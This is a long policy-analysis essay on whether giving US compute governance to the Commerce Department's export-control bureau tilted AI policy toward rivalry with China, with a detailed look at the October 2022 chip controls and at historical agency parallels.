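# Did Placing Compute Governance in the US Export-Control Agency Tilt AI Policy Toward Rivalry With China?

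## What the Bureau of Industry and Security is and what it can control

Since 2022 the United States has governed the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence mainly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Critics argue that this choice turned AI oversight into a contest with China and pushed safety aside. Defenders reply that no other agency had both the legal powers and the information to act.

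### Why regulators look to computing power

People who work on AI policy call this computing power "compute". Specialised chips supply most of it, and developers need it to train and run AI models. Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, restricting or setting conditions on access to compute.

The standard case for governing AI through chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Data, algorithms and finished models are very hard to control because anyone can copy them easily. Chips are physical objects, so a government can stop a particular buyer from getting them, and officials can count them and measure their speed. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a great deal of power, which is difficult to hide. A handful of firms also dominate the main steps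 of production, from chip design to the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a rule that binds a few companies can affect world supply.

Refusing to sell chips to a rival is only one use of these properties. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international chip registry and rules requiring cloud providers and AI developers to report large training runs, or several parties to consent before a risky run goes ahead. These measures could apply to a company in California as easily as to one in Shenzhen. Compute governance can therefore serve safety or rivalry, depending largely on which powers the responsible agency holds. Both uses have limits, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, some small specialised models may be dangerous, and controls give buyers a reason to smuggle.

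### The agency

BIS is small for the work it does. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), and the administration asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. That request would pay for 1,077 positions, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. In *Export Controls* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, counted 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013, with about one in eleven vacant.

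Most of that growth went to work other than licensing. More than half of the new positions went to an office, created in 2022, that protects American information and communications supply chains from foreign adversaries, and most of the rest went to enforcement. Export Administration, the unit that reviews licence applications and writes the rules, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications BIS processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. The 2027 budget request continues the pattern. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of the agency, Kessler (2026) asked for 370 more enforcement positions and 38 more in Export Administration. Those 38 would be for engineers and technical experts who would support enforcement.

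The agency's published mission is to ensure an effective system of export control and treaty compliance and to promote "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". A country can lead only if others are behind it, so an official who takes this goal seriously will care how far behind they are. Kessler described the job as protecting "the crown jewels of the American economy", by which he meant critical technology and supply chains. BIS also runs the investigations that lead to tariffs on national-security grounds, and it enforces a rule against Chinese and Russian software and hardware in connected cars. A mission statement is weak evidence of how officials behave, but this one fits the rest of the agency's work, nearly all of which concerns threats from abroad.

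### Two sets of powers

Commerce is responsible for chip export controls because of a division of labour older than modern AI. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that the Treasury runs financial sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and Commerce licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products that also have military, terrorist, law-enforcement or mass-destruction uses. AI chips are commercial products with military uses, so Commerce controls their export through BIS.

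Its main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this Act BIS can require an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a given country, buyer or use. It has four ways of deciding when a company needs one:

- **Item.** BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has a classification number and a technical description.
- **Destination.** The same item may go freely to an ally and need a licence for an adversary.
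- **User.** The Entity List names foreign parties that officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS added 465 names in 2023, against 185 in 2013.
- **Use.** Rules on weapons programmes and military intelligence can catch even American goods that appear nowhere on the control list.

These controls cover more than goods shipped from the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can regulate goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology. The law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". BIS can act quickly. It can require a single company to get a licence for a named item by sending it an "is-informed letter", without writing a general rule. Most of its general rules can also take effect without prior public comment, an exemption it used in its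 *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

Congress set a slower process for controlling "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. BIS must consult other departments, invite public comment and weigh three factors: how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would slow its spread abroad. All three factors concern the relative position of countries, not accidents or the technology's effect on the people who use it. Whether export law covers AI models as well as chips is a separate question, which came into dispute after a June 2026 order restricted models developed by Anthropic.

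BIS's second power is to collect information. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to answer questions about American industry's capacity to meet defence needs. BIS does this through questionnaires called industrial base surveys. Wilful refusal to answer is an offence, and the Act protects confidential business information in the replies. BIS cannot use a survey to forbid anything, but it can question an American company about a product that will never leave the country, which makes surveys its most direct way to learn about purely domestic activity. In 2024 BIS proposed using this power to collect regular reports on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and lawyers disagreed over whether the Act allowed this. The export-control Act is permanent, but the survey power lapses unless Congress renews it.

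### One licence, step by step

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to ship servers full of advanced AI chips to a locally owned data-centre company in Malaysia. This example uses the chip rules in force from 19 November 2026, as set out in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and GAO's account of the review procedure.

1. **The exporter classifies the product.** Advanced computing chips fall under entry 3A090 of the control list, and servers that contain them under 4A090. The test is technical and rests chiefly on "total processing performance", roughly a chip's calculations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles.

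2. **The exporter checks the destination.** Advanced chips need a licence for a long list of countries, including China and others under a US arms embargo. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it feared that buyers would divert chips. Our Malaysian buyer therefore needs a licence. If its parent company had its headquarters in the United States, the manufacturer could generally ship without one and report the sale.

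3. **The exporter checks the buyer and the use.** It looks for the customer on the Entity List and asks who will use the machines. Anywhere in the world, a sale needs a licence if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. By the published speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, that is somewhat under a thousand chips.

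4. **BIS screens the application.** Officers compare the parties with internal watch lists. They may ask for a check on the buyer before deciding, or a written report on how far the buyer can be trusted. They then refer the case to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

5. **The departments make recommendations.** Each recommends independently that BIS approve the application, deny it or return it without action. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, and officials can appeal from there to more senior committees and in the end to the President.

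6. **BIS records the decision.** For some destinations the policy is case-by-case review. For others it is a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. An approval may carry conditions, such as a bar on sending particular technology onward. BIS can inspect after delivery, although it made only 1,509 end-use checks of all kinds in 2023.

Companies complain about how long this takes. Khalid (2026), in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, cites a US-China Business Council survey of firms facing long delays on sales to China, in which 82 percent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier stood ready to take the order. The council represents companies that want to make those sales, so the figure is best read as their view of the market.

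The other departments have a real say in licensing decisions, but Commerce keeps the files. Officials at State, Defense and Energy told GAO that they lacked ready access to all the relevant information and had sometimes recommended denial only to start the dispute process, which would let them see more of it. The Defense Department said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said those conditions were redundant or did not apply.

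The same friction became public in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, on an export control list for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Two days later, BIS announced the remote-access rule in step 3. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council with the text. So Commerce can hold up a measure that four other agencies want, but its position does not guarantee that it writes the policy.

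### What officials ask, and what they leave out

A licence review examines who the buyer is, who owns it, where the servers will be located, and whether a foreign military or weapons programme might use them. In GAO's account of the procedure, no step requires anyone to find out what model the buyer plans to train, whether its developers have tested it for dangerous capabilities, or whether they could shut it down if it misbehaved. A laboratory in Texas needs no export licence to buy the same servers, however careless its testing.

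The omission has a practical reason. Officials decide on a chip sale before the model exists, and a buyer can use the same chips for thousands of different models, so a reviewer who wanted to ask about safety would often have nothing to examine. Licence conditions are one possible way to address safety. If officials can make a buyer promise not to pass on technology, they could in principle make it promise to test its models, though they would have to justify the demand on grounds of national security or foreign policy.

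In a 2023 forum, Issues in Science and Technology's *Export Control as National Security Policy*, a Yale Law School scholar made the general objection that export controls seek safety by restricting who uses a technology and leave harmful uses alone. This is slightly overstated, because the rules on weapons of mass destruction do restrict uses and would apply to a buyer who wanted chips to help design a pathogen. The objection holds better for harms that involve no foreign enemy, such as an accident at an American company or a model that escapes its developers' control.

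### Cold War origins

The practice of sorting buyers by country goes back to the start of the system. Congress passed the first peacetime export controls in the Export Control Act of 1949 and gave them to a Commerce Department office that was a forerunner of BIS. That year the United States and its Western allies also set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate a blockade of strategic goods. *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, a 2022 history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, presents these controls as a way to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union. A review in Phenomenal World argues that the book overstates this for 1949, when President Truman also wanted export controls to hold down prices at home and Congress argued most fiercely over edible fats and oils. By 1951, with the Korean War under way, the Soviet Union was clearly the target, and Congress named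 it in the law.

China's place in the US export-control system has changed more than once. In 1983 the Reagan administration, which saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, moved it into the most liberal licensing category, alongside Western Europe and Japan. The value of approved licences for China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985. The Commerce Department approved those sales, and the Biden administration used the same department and the same basic tool in October 2022 to cut China off from advanced chips.

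## The argument for a tilt, the argument from authority, and how to test them

In both the 1980s and 2022, Commerce did what the administration of the day wanted, so BIS did not start the contest with China. Critics of its role make the narrower claim that, whatever a President wants from AI policy, the office that carries it out affects the result.

Critics claim that giving compute governance to BIS moved American AI policy away from a safety frame and towards a rivalry frame. The rivalry frame treats AI policy mainly as a contest to stay ahead of another state, here China. The safety frame treats it mainly as a way to reduce the harm that AI systems may do, whoever builds them. One measure can fit both frames. For example, keeping a model that could help design a pathogen away from a hostile army serves either purpose.

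### How an agency could reshape a new task

An agency hires people for the mission it already has. It justifies its decisions in the terms of its statute, collects the data its tools need, and consults the companies and officials it usually deals with. It will therefore tend to handle a new task much like its old one, even if everyone involved means well. Different writers have argued for different parts of this explanation.

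The part of the argument about people comes from work on other agencies. In *Running Aground*, Cuéllar (2007) observed that the political appointees who ran the new Department of Homeland Security would have known they would be judged mainly on counter-terrorism, whatever else their bureaus did. The 2027 budget request for BIS fits this pattern because it puts most of the new staff into enforcement, but it is weak evidence. The request came in 2026, years after BIS took on compute governance, and may simply reflect a smuggling problem.

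The law matters too. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that politicians fight over the structure of government because it helps shape how officials interpret the law. An official who wants to restrict an AI model under export law has to treat it as an item for export. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks regulation should apply to companies rather than models, because developers update their models almost weekly and a company's research practices and internal models matter as well as its products. Ball was not writing about BIS and distrusts central regulators in general, but his reasons are a fair guide to what an export licence leaves out.

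Gupta and Reddie (2026), two researchers at Berkeley, argue in *The LLM Mirage* that compute-based governance persists because it suits the way officials already enforce export controls. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Officials write these controls as thresholds, enforce them by licensing shipments, and audit them by inspecting infrastructure. Compute can be regulated this way, but a user's intentions can't. The "mirage" is the belief that a system's danger depends mainly on how much compute its developers used. For example, the drafters of the 2023 executive order on AI worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they set the threshold for coverage at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which does not directly measure what a model can do.

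Gupta and Reddie give examples of what this kind of threshold misses. Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters, on boards roughly fourteen times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 chip. Someone in China assembled a set of images to train software that recognizes the radars and missile launchers on American destroyers, a task that requires far less than a frontier model. And Chinese companies trained strong language models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules.

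If compliance depends on assets that a few firms control, those firms gain influence over which evidence officials see and which risks they take seriously.

All this supports the general mechanism better than it supports the charge about China. Gupta and Reddie describe American policy drifting from stopping threats towards industrial advantage. One of their main examples is the decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy H200 chips in return for a share of the revenue, which an agency focused on rivalry with China would be unlikely to have wanted. Gupta and Reddie also concentrate on weapons and set aside most civilian harms. They would keep BIS involved, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, measuring what models can do and Commerce then updating its export thresholds to match.

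Their history also suggests that the focus on compute came from outside BIS, which did not need to persuade anyone of it. Machine-learning researchers had found that performance rose predictably with scale. Ben Buchanan, a scholar who later advised the Biden White House on AI, then argued that control over chip exports gave the United States lasting leverage.

A proposal from outside government, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), would have cloud companies check the identity of anyone renting enough compute to train a frontier model, as banks check their customers. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, which was meant to serve domestic safety as well as export control. If the government made safety commitments compulsory, a cloud company could check that a customer had met them before granting access.

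But Egan and Heim's provisional list of signs that a customer might be "high-risk" has seven main entries, and five of them concern sanctions lists, export-control lists or links to particular foreign countries. The other two are unclear funding and a request for an unusual amount of compute. None concerns what the customer's model might be able to do. Egan and Heim were not BIS officials, and they cared about safety, so the agency's staff cannot be the reason for this focus. The lists and the banking model were already available, and they focused on foreigners and suspicious money.

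The strongest rival explanation is that the idea of a race with China was widespread in these years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) traces it to politicians and companies in several countries. Vice President Vance warned a summit in Paris against regulating AI heavily, and OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. None of them needed an export-control agency to give them the idea. A critic of BIS therefore has to show that the agency added to a belief that already existed.

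### Why defenders say the job fell to BIS

The argument from authority starts with Congress's inaction. The fullest survey of the law, the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, and that until Congress acted, officials would have to rely on existing powers.

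In 2024 Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King published a *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, which gave four options for who might oversee frontier AI. The options included a new interagency body, modelled on the committee that reviews foreign investment, and the Commerce Department, drawing on both BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. That December the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill, which did not become law, records testimony that the government might lack the powers to respond to extreme risks from frontier models. In July 2026 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *License to model* that oversight was running increasingly through existing powers and informal coordination.

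The bill's sponsors called it the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, and in their press release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, they spoke of defending frontier models against misuse by foreign adversaries. Even a purpose-built safety office might therefore have framed AI policy as rivalry from the start.

NIST was the obvious alternative, and it sits in the same department as BIS. It develops measurements and standards, but has no general power to make AI companies follow them or hand anything over. The AI Safety Institute, which NIST housed from November 2023, worked mostly with companies that chose to cooperate. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) contrasts this voluntary approach with export controls, which it calls the "toothier part" of American frontier-AI regulation.

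BIS could make demands through its surveys and through letters to individual companies. The surveys are based on Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that officials could also use the existing rules on weapons programmes, known as catch-all controls, against some AI threats, such as help with bioterrorism.

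BIS also had relevant knowledge, since it held licence applications showing who wanted which chips and already dealt with the companies that made them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed a central authority for AI risk inside Commerce partly for this reason, as the authority could work alongside BIS and NIST and deal with many of the same companies. The paper also argued that making one department responsible for both the industry's opportunities and its risks would produce proportionate rules. It anticipated that the authority would need further legislation.

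This is a good case for using BIS to control chips. For the rest, it shows that BIS was the most convenient choice, but it is a weaker case that BIS was the only possible one. Section 705 gives its power to the President, who delegated it to Commerce by executive order and could in principle have delegated it elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to disclose confidential business information for an industry study without accusing them of anything. The President can also attach conditions to federal contracts, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks courts would probably uphold conditions that promote AI safety. The institute still ranks the Defense Production Act and the export rules as more useful than either, and notes that the FTC has dealt mainly with consumer protection and has no tradition of work on weapons.

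BIS's knowledge was also uneven. It knew a great deal about chips and who bought them, but there is much less reason to think it knew how AI laboratories tested their models. Before the 2023 order, it had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994. The export rules also generally exclude published software, so they are a poor tool for models that a company releases openly.

An agency can also have a power without using it. Egan and Heim give the example of American banks, which had a legal duty to report large transactions from the early 1970s. Regulators did not enforce the duty, and banks mostly did not comply, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

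Some critics accept that the executive had to act but object to how it did so. After Commerce used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, argued that the President had taken control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. It called for Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure and court review. On this view, the old statute lacks safeguards suited to its new use, and China is barely relevant.

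Both arguments can be right. The argument from authority explains why officials chose BIS, while the argument for a tilt concerns what happened to the policy afterwards. A reasonable choice could still have tilted policy toward rivalry. The two sides disagree over whether compute governance could have been placed elsewhere and whether that would have made any difference.

### The Coast Guard

Older evidence that an agency's home department matters comes from the Coast Guard. It rescues boaters, inspects ships, polices fisheries and cleans up oil spills, and it also guards ports and intercepts smugglers. In the two years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, it spent 62 percent of its operating hours on work other than homeland security. Congress then moved it from the Department of Transportation to the new Department of Homeland Security, effective in 2003.

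Cohen and colleagues argue that President George W. Bush all but forced agencies to take resources from their older work by giving them new security duties without additional budgets. Many of those involved expected this. A House committee voted to keep the Coast Guard out of the new department, and Congress wrote protections for the Coast Guard's older missions into the law.

The figures come from Cuéllar's later study. Hours spent protecting fisheries and other marine life fell by a third, hours on marine safety by 43 percent and hours on environmental protection by 64 percent. Annual spending on environmental protection dropped from over $250 million in 2001 to under $150 million in 2005, while hours on security work rose by 1,200 percent.

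The objection is that most of these changes began too early for the move to have caused them. Hours fell before the transfer was complete, as Cuéllar says. When the Coast Guard still belonged to Transportation, Stubbs (2002) reported in *Where to Place the U.S. Coast Guard For Success* that port security had gone from under 2 percent of its activity to 56 percent. By Cuéllar's count, the Coast Guard issued about 3.8 new safety and environmental rules a year in the last six Clinton years, 2.6 a year in the first two Bush years and 2 a year inside the new department, so two-thirds of the decline came before the move. These numbers are small and the trend may mean little. A terrorist attack changed the Coast Guard's priorities, and would have done so in any department.

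The remaining claim is Cuéllar's argument that the new department locked in cuts that might otherwise have been temporary. This is plausible, and the environmental budget was still low in 2005, but we can't compare that outcome with what would have happened if the Coast Guard had stayed in the Department of Transportation.

The Coast Guard comparison also reverses the order at BIS, because security crowded out the Coast Guard's established safety work, while at BIS safety was the new task. Cuéllar mentions a closer parallel, the Public Health Service, which was long part of the Treasury. Health was among the Treasury's lowest priorities, and in the late 1930s the Roosevelt administration moved the service to a new agency that would give it higher priority.

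Another of Cuéllar's cases suggests that workload alone can lead an agency to neglect some of its duties. Legislators pressed the federal firearms bureau to investigate more gun crimes without giving it matching resources. Inspectors checked 54.7 percent of licensed gun dealers in 1969 and 4.8 percent in 1998, although growth in the number of dealers explains some of the decline. The BIS unit that handles licences and rules hardly grew in the decade to 2024, so AI safety might have received little attention there even if every official had wanted to work on it.

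### The Atomic Energy Commission

The researchers who wanted one department to handle both promotion and risk management were proposing something the United States had already tried. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and to license the plants for safety.

By the early 1970s the commission's critics thought that the first job had crowded out the second. In 1971 a federal appeals court, ruling on a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, found that the commission had read a new environmental law so narrowly as to defeat its purpose. The commission had fitted the new duty into its old routine by not requiring its licensing boards to consider environmental questions unless somebody raised them. In hearings that began in 1972, several experts from the commission's own laboratories questioned the emergency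 cooling rules that its leaders were defending. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to a separate energy agency.

But it is unclear how much the split achieved. The new regulator inherited the old agency's regulatory staff and many of its habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator's work. Congress also had other reasons for the split in 1974, since the oil embargo had made politicians want an agency for energy research.

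The parallel with BIS has limits too. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the industry it regulated to grow, while BIS restricts what companies may sell. The conflict at BIS would come from its mission to keep the United States ahead in technology, which gives officials a reason to hesitate before slowing an American laboratory but not a Chinese one.

### Three questions to ask of each case

Neither precedent settles the question for BIS. Between 2022 and 2026, BIS or the Commerce Department took five actions that can be used to test the two arguments, and it helps to ask the same questions about each.

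1. **Did the China aim exist before the agency got the task?** If officials elsewhere had already decided to hold China back, BIS carried out the rivalry frame and did not create it. The chip controls of October 2022, which came from the White House, look like a case of this kind. Dated speeches, orders and memoirs are the best evidence. There is a complication, because Presidents choose agencies on purpose. Cohen and colleagues think Bush supported such a large department partly to pursue domestic aims that had nothing to do with security. A President who already thought of AI as a race would naturally turn to the export-control agency, and then the choice of BIS would be a symptom of the rivalry frame.

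2. **Did the agency's legal tools change what officials asked for?** Here one can compare the instruction with the rule. If a President asked for safety information and BIS wrote a rule about foreign buyers, the tools probably did some of the work. If the rule kept the safety questions, as may be true of the one BIS proposed in 2024 on reporting by frontier developers, the argument for a tilt loses ground. It is also worth checking what officials left out because the statute gave them no way to ask for it.

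3. **Would another body have acted differently?** Nobody can rerun 2022 with a different agency, so this is the hardest to answer. The nearest thing to a comparison is NIST's AI institute, whose staff worked in the same department and for the same Presidents but without an export-control mission. If the institute turned towards China when BIS did, the cause probably lay above both of them.

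## The October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022 BIS announced a rule that nearly ended sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and restricted sales of the equipment for making them. The rule was the first large American attempt to steer AI by controlling compute, and BIS still uses the control-list entries created for it. Several officials responsible for the rule have since explained publicly how it came about.

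### Who set the aim

The legal method behind the controls came from Donald Trump's first term. In 2020 American officials wanted to stop Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from spreading its 5G equipment around the world. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made chips for Huawei using American technology, so the officials claimed control over those chips and cut Huawei off. Chris McGuire, a civil servant who worked on China and technology for the National Security Council (NSC) under President Biden, told the podcast host Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that he and his colleagues widened this method, from denying one company any chips to denying a whole country certain types. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that his predecessors had started the technology restrictions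 and his own team had built them into a full strategy.

In 2021 and 2022, McGuire recalled, officials based their strategy on the forecast that AI models would keep improving quickly as developers used more compute. If so, AI would soon matter a great deal in military logistics, battlefield decisions and cyberattacks. The United States and its allies controlled the supply of the chips that provided this compute. Some officials were certain of the forecast, while McGuire thought it a strong possibility. He and his colleagues judged that the controls would be worthwhile even if the forecast was wrong.

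Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, gave a similar account in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. The process began in 2021, when a small group of officials arrived at the White House. They justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and Buchanan thinks that case holds whether or not anyone builds human-level AI.

Sullivan told Schneider, in *Jake Sullivan*, that he had believed from the beginning that competition between the United States and China was a defining feature of modern geopolitics, and that he had set up a new NSC directorate for technology and national security. In July 2021 he was already describing China's effort to make the internet serve autocracy (Sullivan 2021, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

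Sullivan (2022) gave the fullest public statement of the aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech to a technology conference on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He added that the controls on Russia that year had shown that export restrictions could harm adversaries and, over time, weaken their armies. He listed AI as one of several computing technologies that mattered, and did not discuss accidents or AI safety.

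The sliding scale let China buy better chips as American chips improved, which kept the gap between the two countries' chips about the same, whereas a fixed limit widens that gap with every new American chip. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), a questioner asked Estevez, the head of BIS, whether the limit on chips would move, and he said he expected it to stay where it was.

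Two weeks after Sullivan's speech, Tarun Chhabra, who ran the new directorate, explained how the White House chose what to control. In Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he said there was no sense in restricting a technology that China could copy overnight or that a firm in another country would sell instead. The best targets were important technologies that took years of engineering experience to master, such as chipmaking machines. These criteria are sensible for judging whether a control will work, but they do not measure how dangerous a technology is to the public.

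### What BIS contributed

BIS helped shape the October rule alongside the White House. Estevez told Congress in July 2022 that he was reviewing export policy towards China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) described the rule as part of that review. The agency had also begun restricting individual companies. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) dates the first public news of limits on Nvidia and AMD to 1 September, two weeks before Sullivan's speech, so he was describing a policy that was already under way.

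At the CNAS event on 27 October, Estevez called the rule "business as usual" for BIS, and possibly the most complex it had ever written. He praised his staff for knowing how to use the agency's legal tools. He said the law lets BIS control what Americans do to help certain foreign projects, so BIS decided to stop them from helping China make the most advanced chips. A reporter asked how many people had left their jobs as a result, and Estevez said he did not know.

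Estevez also said the policy came from above his agency. He said BIS had "guidance from the top" to protect American technology, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told him to protect national security, and nobody had ever asked him to balance this against trade. McGuire and Buchanan both worked in the White House and had some reason to credit it with the leading role. Estevez had reason to credit BIS instead, since he had opened the event by talking about making his little-known agency better known, but he agreed with them.

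### What the rule covered

The rule itself is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It created entry 3A090 on the control list for advanced chips. A chip fell under this entry if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips, leaving aside memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Fast links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.
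- It scored 4,800 or more on the speed-times-bits measure that BIS still uses, counted in trillions of operations per second.

Nvidia's A100, which AI companies used widely at the time, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, giving it a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the threshold. Nvidia listed its links at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the threshold, so the A100 met both conditions. The controls didn't cover chips that met only one, and Nvidia soon sold China a version with slower links. The H100, which Nvidia launched the same year, scores nearly 16,000, so American buyers were already moving to chips with more than three times the performance that BIS would allow in China.

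Whether anyone needed a licence for an A100 depended on where the chip was going.

| Who wanted to use an A100 in late 2022 | Licence needed under the new chip entry? |
|---|---|
| A laboratory in Shanghai | Yes |
| An American company's office in Shanghai | Yes |
| A laboratory in Texas | No |
| A Chinese company renting the chip in a Texas data centre | No |

Officials would presume denial of license applications for the laboratory in Shanghai, while the laboratory in Texas could train any model. BIS also exempted deemed exports from the new chip requirement, so a Chinese engineer in Texas could work with the controlled technology.

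The last row of the table is a large gap in the controls. McGuire acknowledged to Mallaby in 2026 that Chinese companies could still legally train their models on American cloud services. He thought there had once been an argument for allowing this, since an American company can cut off a customer whose computing it hosts. The gap still shows how much the policy depended on the export licence.

The rule went well beyond individual chips. BIS required licences for a wide range of items destined for supercomputers in China, including some foreign-made ones. It further restricted 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including several national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek. It restricted equipment and components for Chinese factories that made advanced chips. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to chips made in foreign factories.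 TSMC, for example, could not make an advanced chip to a Chinese company's design and ship it to China.

Under the controls, China could still buy and make the older kinds of chip used in cars and washing machines. BIS gave non-Chinese companies a temporary licence to keep assembling and testing the restricted chips in China if the finished goods were for customers outside China. It also promised to consider licence applications from American and allied chip factories in China case by case, based on the level of technology, the customers and the company's plans for complying with the rule.

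### The reasons BIS gave

BIS gave three reasons for the rule. It said advanced computing was helping China modernise its armed forces by speeding up planning and improving radar and electronic jamming. It said the technology was also helping China design nuclear weapons and advanced missiles, and that the Chinese government was using AI to watch and track its citizens without regard for their human rights.

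BIS did not mention accidents, AI systems escaping human control, or misuse by anyone other than a state. Its "anti-terrorism" controls came nearest, but they belong to an old legal category for exports to countries such as Iran, Syria and North Korea. The human-rights ground does concern harm to ordinary people from AI, though BIS cited only harm by the Chinese government.

The limits of export law explain why officials did not mention accidents, but not why they did not mention terrorists, since they could have used the existing rules on biological and chemical weapons to raise that danger.

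BIS's official reasons, which concern particular military uses and abuses, are also narrower than Sullivan's stated aim of keeping the largest possible lead. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology and a critic of the controls, cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, for the view that export controls were not designed to preserve American technological dominance. If Wolf is right, the White House gave BIS a purpose that did not suit its main tool.

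BIS justified banning sales to all of China, including its universities and online shops, rather than only to military users, by citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's effort to remove barriers between civilian and military industry. BIS said this made it harder to tell which goods would end up in weapons, and so weakened controls aimed at particular uses.

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, turns this into a general theory. The harder it is for a state to tell another country's civilian industry from its military industry, the more likely the state is to restrict trade with the whole country. Kot argues that American policy moved this way from the 1990s onwards, as the line between the two in China became less clear. This is a plausible reason for treating all of China as one buyer, although Kot warns against reading too much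 into a single case. It is a weaker explanation of why officials wanted the limit on chips to stay fixed as technology improved, which follows more naturally from wanting a growing lead.

Critics also object that nobody weighed the costs. Sullivan described his approach as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of vital technologies. He told Schneider that officials considered how China might retaliate before they acted, and designed the controls to avoid an escalating spiral. Triolo replies that the government did no cost-benefit analysis of the October rule, and that the yard soon became very large. For example, BIS's threshold for advanced logic chips included the 14- and 16-nanometre generation, when leading manufacturers had already moved on to 7 and 5 nanometres.

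The law did not require such an analysis. BIS classed the rule as a military or foreign affairs matter, which exempted it from the ordinary review of significant regulations. For the chipmaking equipment, BIS also avoided the slower process for emerging and foundational technologies, citing an urgent need to counter China. The public had until 12 December to comment, but the rule was already in force. Neither AI-safety researchers nor chip companies had a formal chance to suggest changes beforehand, although Estevez said the rule was not a complete shock to industry.

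### From AI-safety researchers to the White House

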